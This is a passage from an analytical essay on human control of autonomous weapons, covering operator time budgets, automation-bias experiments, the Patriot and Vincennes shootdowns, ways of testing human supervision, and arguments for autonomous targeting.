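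Mission command was designed for people, and some of its principles transfer poorly to machines. The paper's review reproduces an earlier assessment, which found that competence and risk acceptance apply to machines, that shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only partly, and that mutual trust does not apply. A human subordinate may realize that an order no longer serves its purpose. To assure a machine in that role, testers would need a measurable definition of following the commander's intent, which is about as hard to write as a definition of a lawful target.

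Devitt proposed an earlier version of the idea in 2023 that is easier to test. It uses "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. People decide beforehand which bounded actions a system may take in each of a range of scenarios, and testers can present those scenarios and check how the system responds.

| Wording | What it would require of a missile battery |
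|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | A trained crew with the information, time and means to intervene |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Orders and limits that reflect a commander's judgment, at a level suited to the weapon |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | A human legal assessment, limits on targets, area and time, and a way to deactivate the battery |
| Control and human judgment | A human judgment about the attack, put into effect by people or by built-in limits |
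| Meaningful human command | A commander's intent and constraints, within which the battery chooses its own shots |

### Control at different times

Engineers exercise some control during design, years before anyone fires. They decide the lowest speed at which a defensive system will treat an object as a missile, whether the system can change its own settings, and what it does when it loses contact with its crew. These choices apply to every later use, but the engineers make them without knowing the circumstances of any particular engagement.

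Before a mission, commanders can limit where a weapon operates, for how long and against which targets. To see how much these limits can achieve, suppose a weapon is searching for a type of military lorry, and drones have just confirmed that the search area contains no civilian lorries that resemble it. On average, one similar-looking civilian lorry enters each 100 square kilometres every two hours, at random times.

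| Area searched | Duration | Chance that a similar civilian lorry enters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres | 1 hour | 39% |
| 100 square kilometres | 10 minutes | 8% |
| 10 square kilometres | 10 minutes | 0.8% |

The software is equally bad at telling the lorries apart in all three cases, but the commander has reduced the danger about fiftyfold by deciding where and for how long it may search.

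Limits on target type work best when an object's status is unlikely to change between the decision and the strike. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Its counterexample is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon arrives. An earlier UN draft contained the ICRC's restriction, but the chair's July 2026 draft did not.

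At launch, a person can judge a particular target using current information. After launch, a person may still be able to redirect the missile, destroy it in flight or break off the attack, if the missile has a data link and a design that allows this.

Many missiles already complete their flight without human input. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missile flies for 60 seconds, receives updates from the launching aircraft for the first 45, and relies on its own radar seeker for the last 15. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 3.75 kilometres in those 15 seconds. Before the updates stop, somebody needs good reason to believe that no other aircraft will come close enough for the seeker to mistake it for the target.

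Whether such a missile counts as an autonomous weapon depends partly on who chose the target. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the chair distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined and a category within which the system chooses, much as the US directive does. But the final UN text, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses, classifies systems by what they can do. A missile that can also search for any aircraft of a certain type may therefore count as autonomous even when a pilot has selected its target.

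### Is control before launch enough?

One view is that people can exercise control by making all the necessary judgments beforehand. Israel told the expert group that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Older weapons also support this view, since the law does not forbid artillery shells on the ground that nobody can recall them once fired.

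The ICRC's reading of the law partly supports this answer. The ICRC told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon directly. However, it also includes limits on operation and the ability to deactivate a weapon in the minimum, so it does not conclude that control can always end at launch.

The opposing view is that a decision before launch rests on facts that may change before impact. Soldiers may surrender, or civilians may enter a building. International humanitarian law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, which is impossible if no one can still stop or redirect the weapon. Bangladesh warned the group that indirect control could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

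Each answer is right for some weapons, depending on whether the relevant facts have time to change between the last human decision and impact. An interceptor that flies for 10 seconds towards an incoming missile leaves almost no time for the missile to become a protected object. A weapon that searches a district for an hour leaves plenty of time for the facts to change, so control before launch is enough only if the permission expires quickly or a person can still call off the attack.

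### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe control with three labels. With a human "in the loop", the system does nothing until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene once the system is running.

Labels such as "in the loop" are convenient, but they describe a whole system by the human role at one step. A missile battery tracks objects, identifies them, estimates ranges, launches interceptors and guides them, and the human role can differ at each step. A crew might approve every launch but have no influence on the software that selects which tracks appear on the display. Describing this system as "in the loop" would be accurate for the launch but would misrepresent how the target was chosen.

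The labels also leave out how good the control is. A reviewer who approves each target after 20 seconds, as some Israeli officers reported of Lavender, is in the loop. A ship's crew that has cleared the surrounding sea, set a minimum target speed and switched on an automatic defence for five minutes may be out of the loop, yet could have better grounds for believing that the next shot will be lawful. An assessor needs to know what the person knew, how long they had and what happens if they do nothing, none of which the labels show.

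### What a person can do in eight seconds

A time budget describes human control more usefully. In an invented example, a radar detects a missile 30 kilometres from a port, closing at 1 kilometre per second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. The defending battery's radar and software need 12 seconds to establish a reliable track. The battery is some distance to the side, and its interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the missile's path, which leaves a person 8 seconds to decide whether to fire.

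The missile is 18 kilometres away when the person's time begins and 10 kilometres away when it ends. In general, if D is the detection distance and v the closing speed, the person has D/v minus the tracking time and the interceptor's flight time. Small changes in these quantities have large effects:

| Case | Time for a person |
|---|---|
| As described | 8 seconds |
| The interceptor must hit at least 3 kilometres from the port | 5 seconds |
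| Tracking takes 6 seconds instead of 12 | 14 seconds |
| The radar detects the missile at 22 kilometres | None |
| The missile closes at 1.5 kilometres per second | None, and the interceptor arrives 2 seconds late |
| Four missiles arrive together and one person must judge each | 2 seconds each |

The first row has no slack because the interception would take place over the port. The faster-tracking case shows that automation can give people more time. If better software saves 6 seconds, the crew can use them to think, although a commander might prefer to fire earlier and leave time for a second interceptor.

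A surrogate network helps in the same way. The simulation in the 2023 surface-to-air study took longer than this engagement to estimate one maximum range, but a trained model could provide an estimate without using any of the crew's 8 seconds.

If a person has 8 seconds to respond, and noticing the prompt takes 2 and pressing a button takes 1, 5 seconds remain for thinking. That may be enough time to check one or two prepared questions, such as whether the track lies in an airline corridor or whether a friendly aircraft is due on that course, but it is too little to consult another headquarters or work out an unfamiliar situation. The crew must therefore prepare by learning the flight schedule and agreeing in advance which signs should make them hold fire. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use such short intervals well.

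Designers also exercise control over future engagements when they decide what the system does if the operator does not respond. Suppose an operator fails to respond in time in one engagement out of 20. If the battery needs consent to fire, it will let through one real missile in 20. If it fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, it will attack one in 20 of the harmless aircraft that it has mistaken for missiles and that an attentive operator would have spared. Requiring consent is the safer default near an airport in peacetime. The case for a veto is much stronger for a warship under attack by dozens of missiles on an otherwise empty sea.

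The crew could also keep control after launch. If it can destroy the interceptor until 2 seconds before impact, the crew has 8 more seconds to check the track, with better radar data. This doubles the time for judgment without delaying the defence. It requires a reliable data link and a safe place for the debris to fall, and if the crew breaks off the attack by mistake, there is no time to launch another interceptor.

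### Who computed the shot, and who authorised it?

Recent trials divide the work between human and machine in different ways. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. According to Saab's announcement that June, the agent flew the aircraft through simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. Nobody launched a missile, though the opponent in the third flight was a real Gripen D.

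The software computed when to shoot, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Saab's announcement leaves open whether Centaur estimated the engagement zone itself or used an estimate from the aircraft's existing software. An assessor would need to know, because a retrained agent and an unchanged range estimator require different evidence. Centaur also chose the aircraft's course, which affected which shots became possible and how much time the pilot had to consider them. The pilot was therefore "in the loop" for firing, but not for the manoeuvres that led up to it.

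In December 2025 an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone in Australia with an AIM-120 missile. According to Boeing, a crewed Super Hornet supplied targeting data, the MQ-28 adjusted its own position for the shot, and an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft authorised the engagement. This account identifies who gave permission but not the software that calculated whether the target was in range.

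The Turkish company Baykar had announced a similar shot days earlier. Its uncrewed Kızılelma aircraft tracked a jet-powered target with its own radar and hit it with a Gökdoğan missile. The announcement mainly described the aircraft, radar and missile, and gave no comparable account of who authorised the launch.

These are manufacturers' descriptions of planned tests. Everyone involved knew in advance what the target was, so the person with authority to fire did not have to identify an unknown target under pressure. The tests show that engineers can keep the authority to fire with a person while software flies the aircraft, but they provide little evidence about how well that person would judge a doubtful target.

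The Australian shot also shows why it can be hard to say which system people are supposed to control. In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the part that finds, confirms or attacks a target may change from one engagement to the next. If another aircraft had supplied the targeting data to the MQ-28, the operator might have seen the same request for permission, based on different evidence. Approval of one combination of sensors and weapons should not automatically cover the others.

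### What a reviewer could check

The measures in the UN drafts contain no numbers and, as the ICRC told the expert group, set no maximum area or duration for an autonomous weapon's operation. A reviewer would need figures for the particular weapon from the developer and the armed force, and could then test four conditions.

The operator must see the information the decision depends on. For a range estimate, this includes the safety margin, any assumption about how the target will react, and a warning when conditions fall outside the operating envelope. For the target's identity, it includes where the identification came from and how old it is. A reviewer can test the display by pausing an exercise, blanking the screen and asking operators what they are about to attack and why the system recommends it; the display fails if they can report only a confidence score.

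The operator must also have enough time to decide, which a reviewer can measure from system logs. The measurement should run from when the necessary information appears to the last moment when a refusal would still prevent the launch. An average is not sufficient because it can hide engagements with too little time. If operators have 10 seconds in nine engagements out of ten and 1 second in the tenth, the average is 9.1 seconds, but they have almost no control in the tenth. The tests should include several threats at once, because that is when the time per decision shrinks most.

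Operators can refuse a shot only if the control works and their organisation lets them use it. A reviewer can insert a friendly aircraft into an exercise, have an operator refuse the shot, and confirm that no part of the system launches anyway. The reviewer should also check what the system does if the operator doesn't respond, who can overrule a refusal, and whether operators have to justify refusing but not firing. Having to justify only refusals would push operators towards consent even if the control worked perfectly.

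Finally, the system itself must enforce the limits on area, duration, target type and number of shots, because an instruction in a manual does not stop a weapon that has drifted out of its permitted area. Testers can feed the system a false position outside the boundary, let the permitted time run out, or cut the data link, and see whether it holds fire. Testing alone gives modest confidence because, as with live launches, a short run without failures cannot rule out occasional ones. But a rule such as "no launch after 12:00" is simple enough for engineers to verify formally, though the proof holds only if the clock is right and no other software can change the rule.

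## Do people catch the machine's errors?

An operator who has the right information, enough time and a working way to refuse can still approve a wrong recommendation. Armed forces count on human supervision to stop faulty software from doing harm, and testers can measure how often this safeguard fails.

Some failures come from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and others from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice when it is right. An invented example shows why an assessor needs figures for both. Software recommends firing at 1,000 aircraft, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer stops 30 of those 50 but also blocks 3% of the 950 correct ones, or about 29. The total number of mistakes falls only from 50 to 49, but 20 are now shots at the wrong aircraft and 29 are failures to fire at real threats. That is a large improvement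 beside a civilian airport but could be a disaster on a ship under missile attack.

### Cadets and civilians on the same task

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* presents the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the image hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then called the aircraft friendly or enemy, and the cadet could keep or change their first answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described in the instructions as either extensively tested or still being tested. The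 advice was randomly right or wrong.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university. They did the same task in 2022.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
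| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of changing answers, 14% and 23%, but on either count the cadets changed theirs less often.

Unlike the public, the cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as better tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. A developer who exaggerates how well it has tested an aid could therefore make careful operators more likely to accept the aid's errors.

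The 3.9% figure understates how often cadets followed wrong advice when they received it. It appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets followed that advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Cadets kept their first answer after correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds. If the advice was correct in about 258 of those rounds, they "rejected" it almost nine times out of ten. But the cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right, so correct advice must often have matched their first answer, and the 229 rounds probably include many in which they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject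 good advice than to accept bad advice, but these counts are too ambiguous to establish that.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military education and exposure to AI, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background made no measurable difference in the team's statistical model. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, when guessing would score 50%, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

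Other limits make it risky to apply the result to a missile crew. Cadets are not serving operators. Fewer than half of those invited took part, for a small amount of course credit, in an online survey that typically lasted 12 minutes and put nobody's life at risk. AI tools spread rapidly in the three years between the two samples, and this may have changed how young people in general treat AI advice. The experiment measured errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, but could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An air-defence crew could make that second kind of error by overlooking a missile that its software had not flagged.

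The 702 civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that more knowledge corrects this. However, these rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, people who changed their answers less may simply have missed useful corrections more often.

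### Advice that people cannot check

People deferred to the machine far more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemy and half as civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a simulated missile.

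Although the robot had told participants that it could be wrong, they reversed their identification 58% of the time when it disagreed in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% of the time in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41%, worse than a coin toss, in the second. In both experiments, they would have done better on average to ignore the robot.

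Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model real military targeting, and a half-remembered image is poor evidence for anyone. Their percentages count only cases in which the robot disagreed, so they are not directly comparable with the West Point ones. Still, the tasks differ in whether participants could check the advice, which matters for weapons. In the easier West Point rounds, participants could compare the aircraft with a guide and see that the advice was wrong, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on what they remembered. Those who felt less sure of their memory were more likely to give in.

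Human approval is a better check on identifications than on range estimates. A pilot cannot judge by eye whether a missile will reach 12 miles or 14, so approval gives almost no protection against a wrong range, and the safety margin and envelope monitor have to provide it. A pilot may be able to check whether the target is flying along an airline route, so approval can help catch a wrong identification if the pilot's evidence is independent of the machine's.

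In both sets of experiments, participants also gave their own answer before they received any advice. A targeting display that draws a box around a suspected target gives the advice first, so the operator may never form an independent view. Neither study tested how people perform when the advice comes first.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a missile from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the battery, without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) counts these incidents as three of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

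The missile attacks that crews were looking for were very rare. According to a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, crews that approved every alarm would have fired at 41 friendly aircraft while countering nine real attacks.

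The Army had prepared its Patriot crews for the opposite situation, in which missiles are common and hesitation is fatal. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Army guidance made automatic engagement the default and that reviewers criticized training for relying on rote drills instead of judgement. Crews also trusted Patriot more because of its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Yet in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, which Ding cites, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

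Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Ding writes that Patriot's difficulty telling friend from foe had already appeared in training exercises, and that allied pilots feared flying near the batteries because the radars often locked on to them. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. In the F/A-18C case, Patriot radars close to one another had tracked the same aircraft and produced a false ballistic missile trajectory. A crew with a minute to act can do little to find out that the missile on its screen isn't real.

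The F/A-18C shootdown came after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense. It quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as saying that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Requiring someone to press a button does not give that person any new grounds for refusing.

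### What the *Vincennes* crew saw

On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

When Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down, the ship's Aegis combat system measured the airliner's position, speed and height accurately, but people had to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues, like Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, claim that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft. In an endorsement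 to the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft.

The crew misidentified the airliner within about three minutes of take-off. An operator received a radio reply with a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was transmitting a different code. The operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield, and its search area did not automatically follow the aircraft, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator then entered the airliner into the system as an F-14. This made a mistaken inference look like an authoritative identification, and the people who relied on it were, if anything, trusting the equipment too much.

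The altitude reports were wrong even though the consoles displayed the correct altitude. The airliner climbed throughout its flight, but one officer repeatedly reported, eventually by shouting, that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without looking at the console directly in front of them. The adviser later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The adviser failed to check correct data, and there is no sign that they had considered the data and distrusted it. The captain was watching a large screen that could not display altitude in real time.

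Nobody has fully explained the false reports of a descent. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested that stress had led the officer to see what he would expect to see in an attack. Ding gives more weight to the design of the display. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, sometimes in their heads. Somebody may also have mistaken the decreasing distance for a decreasing altitude.

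Another possibility is a mix-up of track numbers. According to one reconstruction that Ding describes, Aegis changed the airliner's number and gave the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received an accurate reading for the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

It is also unclear how much the error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was closing fast, had come from a military airfield and did not answer warnings. The captain had known of the approaching aircraft for about four minutes, and Crist estimated that he had less than one minute to decide.

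Investigators could compare the crew's beliefs with the display only because Aegis had recorded its data. Without those recordings, the crew's version might have been accepted. Crowe's first public account, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, described an aircraft diving outside the air corridor, but the tapes showed it climbing inside the corridor. Any programme that relies on human supervision needs to record what the operator's display showed, since operators may sincerely misremember it.

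### Why a better aid can be harder to supervise

Experiments suggest that a more accurate aid does not make its supervisor's job easier. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

An operator who checks an aid that is wrong once in ten cases will often find an error, but if the aid is wrong once in 1,000, the operator may check for weeks and find nothing. The operator will then probably start to check less carefully, and also gets little practice at recognizing a fault. Developers tend to remove the obvious errors first, so the ones that remain are more likely to look plausible. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a related problem in civil aviation, where automation has made flying much safer but gives pilots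 fewer chances to practise taking over in a difficult situation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch 80% of the errors, so they miss an error in 2% of cases. Developers then improve the aid until it is wrong in 1% of cases. If operators still caught 80% of its errors, they would miss an error in 0.2% of cases. If they now catch only 30%, they miss one in 0.7% of cases. This is still an improvement on the old aid, but that rate is 3.5 times what an assessor would predict from the old catch rate.

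A small improvement in a decision aid's accuracy could even do harm. If its error rate fell from 10% to 8% while the share of errors that operators catch fell from 80% to 70%, the share of cases with an uncaught error would rise from 2% to 2.4%. An armed force that upgrades a decision aid therefore has to retest its operators as well as the software.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

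Relying on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the most effective designs prompt users to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen that lists five reasons for calling an aircraft hostile might therefore help less than one that shows the aircraft's altitude over the past minute and prompts the operator to check whether it is climbing.

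Warnings alone have a poor record. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel. Tesla made its alerts more prominent in 2023, but the effect was still unclear when they wrote.

After the *Vincennes* inquiry, the US defence secretary announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This would have given the captain the fact he was missing, and it might have helped. The accident suggests this remedy, but finding out whether it works requires comparing crews who use the new display with crews who don't.

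The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect. The West Point result and the Patriot crews' reliance on rote drills are both consistent with it, but neither isolates the effect of a particular course. Comparing the Army with the Navy is also inconclusive. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a Navy culture in which several sailors work to identify each aircraft and are taught that the equipment can fail, yet the *Vincennes* disaster happened in that culture.

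Testing how candidates respond to wrong advice would be a safer basis for selecting operators than a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, because the evidence on attitudes is mixed. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports on an experiment with real and synthetic faces, in which people with a positive view of AI seemed to be at greater risk of being misled by it. In the West Point comparison, however, attitudes to AI had no measurable effect on whether people followed wrong advice.

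### Putting a number on supervision

In a simple test of whether a crew catches the machine's errors, testers can give the crew some recommendations they know to be wrong during a realistic exercise and count how many the crew rejects. They also count how many correct recommendations the crew rejects, since a crew could catch every error by rejecting everything.

As with test launches, if testers plant 59 errors and crews catch them all, testers can be 95% confident that crews miss fewer than 5% of wrong recommendations. If crews miss one, testers need 93 planted errors to support the same claim. They should spread the errors over many crews, because they would learn little about the others from 59 successes by one excellent operator. They should also plant different kinds of errors, because a crew that catches an airliner marked as a bomber may still miss a track number that has moved to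 another aircraft.

Planted errors must also be about as rare as real ones. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases but the exercise contains an error in one of every five, the crew will soon become suspicious and catch more errors than it would in service. At a realistic rate, including 59 errors requires about 5,900 recommendations, which takes a lot of simulator time.

The crew must not be able to guess when the test is coming. Ding describes a report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, that appeared three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown but relied on interviews from before it. The auditors found that Aegis crews in sea trials could work out the direction, timing and type of the test threats, partly because other aircraft left the area beforehand. Those crews knew that the next aircraft to appear would be a target, whereas the problem for the *Vincennes*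 crew was deciding whether an aircraft was a target.

Armed forces also need to run these tests while they can still change the design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Ding's cases support this. Operators tried both Aegis and Patriot near the end of development, when changes were slow and expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. User tests had revealed the problem, but the money was already spent, and the Army fielded the interface anyway.

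## What is the case for autonomous targeting?

People miss many of a machine's errors and make some of their own, so some engineers and governments want machines to do more of the targeting. They argue that machines would show more restraint than frightened soldiers, react faster than any crew, keep working when jamming cuts their link to a pilot, and protect a country from rivals that automate first. The argument for engagement-zone aids is more modest, because the pilot still decides whether to fire.

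### Restraint and precision

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2015) calls the present level of civilian casualties unacceptable and argues that autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. Such weapons would feel no anger or fear and could combine information from many sensors. Designers could also prevent "scenario fulfillment", the human habit of fitting new evidence to an expected story, which Arkin sees as a factor in the *Vincennes* disaster.

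Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, supports this with a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, defined as damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Troops with high anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. The survey is good evidence that anger affects conduct, but it does not measure how often troops shoot the wrong person, which is the rate an autonomous weapon would have to improve on.

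The most persuasive part of the argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits too long before firing at an approaching car may die, so the soldier may fire while still unsure. If a robot is at the checkpoint instead, the army risks only a machine by waiting.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter, although the law does not reduce the decision to one. Let *p* be the chance that the car is hostile, *C* the harm of killing innocent occupants, and *L* the harm of letting an attacker through. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the two harms are equal, the guard needs to be more than 50% sure. If an attacker would destroy only a robot, and that loss is 1/99 as bad as killing innocent occupants, the guard needs to be more than 99% sure.

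But a remotely controlled robot offers the same benefit, since its operator is also out of danger. Arkin also wants autonomous weapons to work alongside soldiers, and those soldiers' lives would again depend on how quickly the robot fired.

The US government has put more weight on precision. Its 2018 working paper for the CCW talks, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, argues that automating the identification, selection and engagement of targets can reduce harm to civilians. One of its examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of US sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads.

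These are real advantages, but a laser-guided bomb follows a spot of light that a crew has placed on the target. The bridge example is evidence for better guidance and has no bearing on whether a machine should choose what to bomb. The CBU-105 bomb comes closer to autonomous targeting. It releases submunitions whose sensors search for tanks and armoured vehicles, instead of scattering explosives over the whole area. A person still chooses the area, though, and the United States paper gives no figures for the civilian harm avoided.

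No published study appears to have compared how often autonomous weapons and soldiers harm civilians in similar situations. In principle, testers could show soldiers and software the same recorded checkpoint encounters and count the wrong decisions to fire. If soldiers wrongly fired at one civilian car in 1,000, testers would need to run the software on about 3,000 civilian cars without a mistake to be 95% confident that it was better. Soldiers would probably do better in this test than at a real checkpoint, because recordings would not reproduce the fear that makes them fire too early.

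Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" still to solve. Kateryna Bondar, a military technology researcher at CSIS, said in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian.

A recent case shows that autonomy alone does not bring restraint. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports, citing the New York Times, that a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that the drone was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall, and that its debris killed the three people. Ukrainian investigators concluded from this and other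 wreckage that Russia lets AI choose the final target. That account comes from one side in the war, and a human pilot might have aimed at the same petrol station.

Arkin proposes using autonomous weapons only for specialized missions in wars between states, where they are less likely to encounter civilians, and giving people a way to override them. The suggested missions include guarding the perimeter of a demilitarized zone, which is a narrow task because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to be there. They also include clearing rooms, which is harder to defend as a narrow task because families may be inside. Arkin also supported a moratorium until researchers could establish whether the benefits were real.

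### Speed

Some attacks come too fast for a crew to judge each shot, as the earlier time budget for a port showed. Armed forces therefore gave defensive weapons automatic modes decades ago. In slides for NDIA (2014), a US defence industry association, Arkin counted the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system as lethal autonomy already in use and wrote that the "increasing tempo of warfare forces it upon us".

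Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming objects without a further command. A land-based version protects bases from rockets, mortar bombs and artillery shells. The United States paper claims that this version has a humanitarian benefit, because stopping incoming fire gives commanders more time to consider their response. If their base has survived the first salvo, they have less need to fire back immediately at a launch site that may be surrounded by houses.

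These weapons operate within tight limits. They protect a ship, a base or a small area, and they fire at objects that move in ways few harmless objects do. A crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can switch it off. The US directive on autonomous weapons exempts some of these systems from its senior-level review, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people.

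The precedent therefore only weakly supports using weapons that search for targets over a wide area. *Robots and Respect*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, distinguishes automatic systems such as Phalanx from more complex ones, whose behaviour people might be able to explain only by guessing at the machine's "reasons" in each case.

Long service also reveals little about how safe the automatic modes are. A ship can carry Phalanx for years without facing a missile attack, and those years do not test whether the gun would fire on a friendly aircraft during one. Patriot had been in service for many years before it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

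Drones have made the argument from speed more pressing. In December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that its forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The interception rate does not show how much software contributed. The Kyiv Independent article describes interceptor drones that pilots steered by video and that mostly lacked AI guidance. It describes interceptors as one of the most promising uses for AI, because Russian drones have begun to manoeuvre and software can react without the delay of a radio link.

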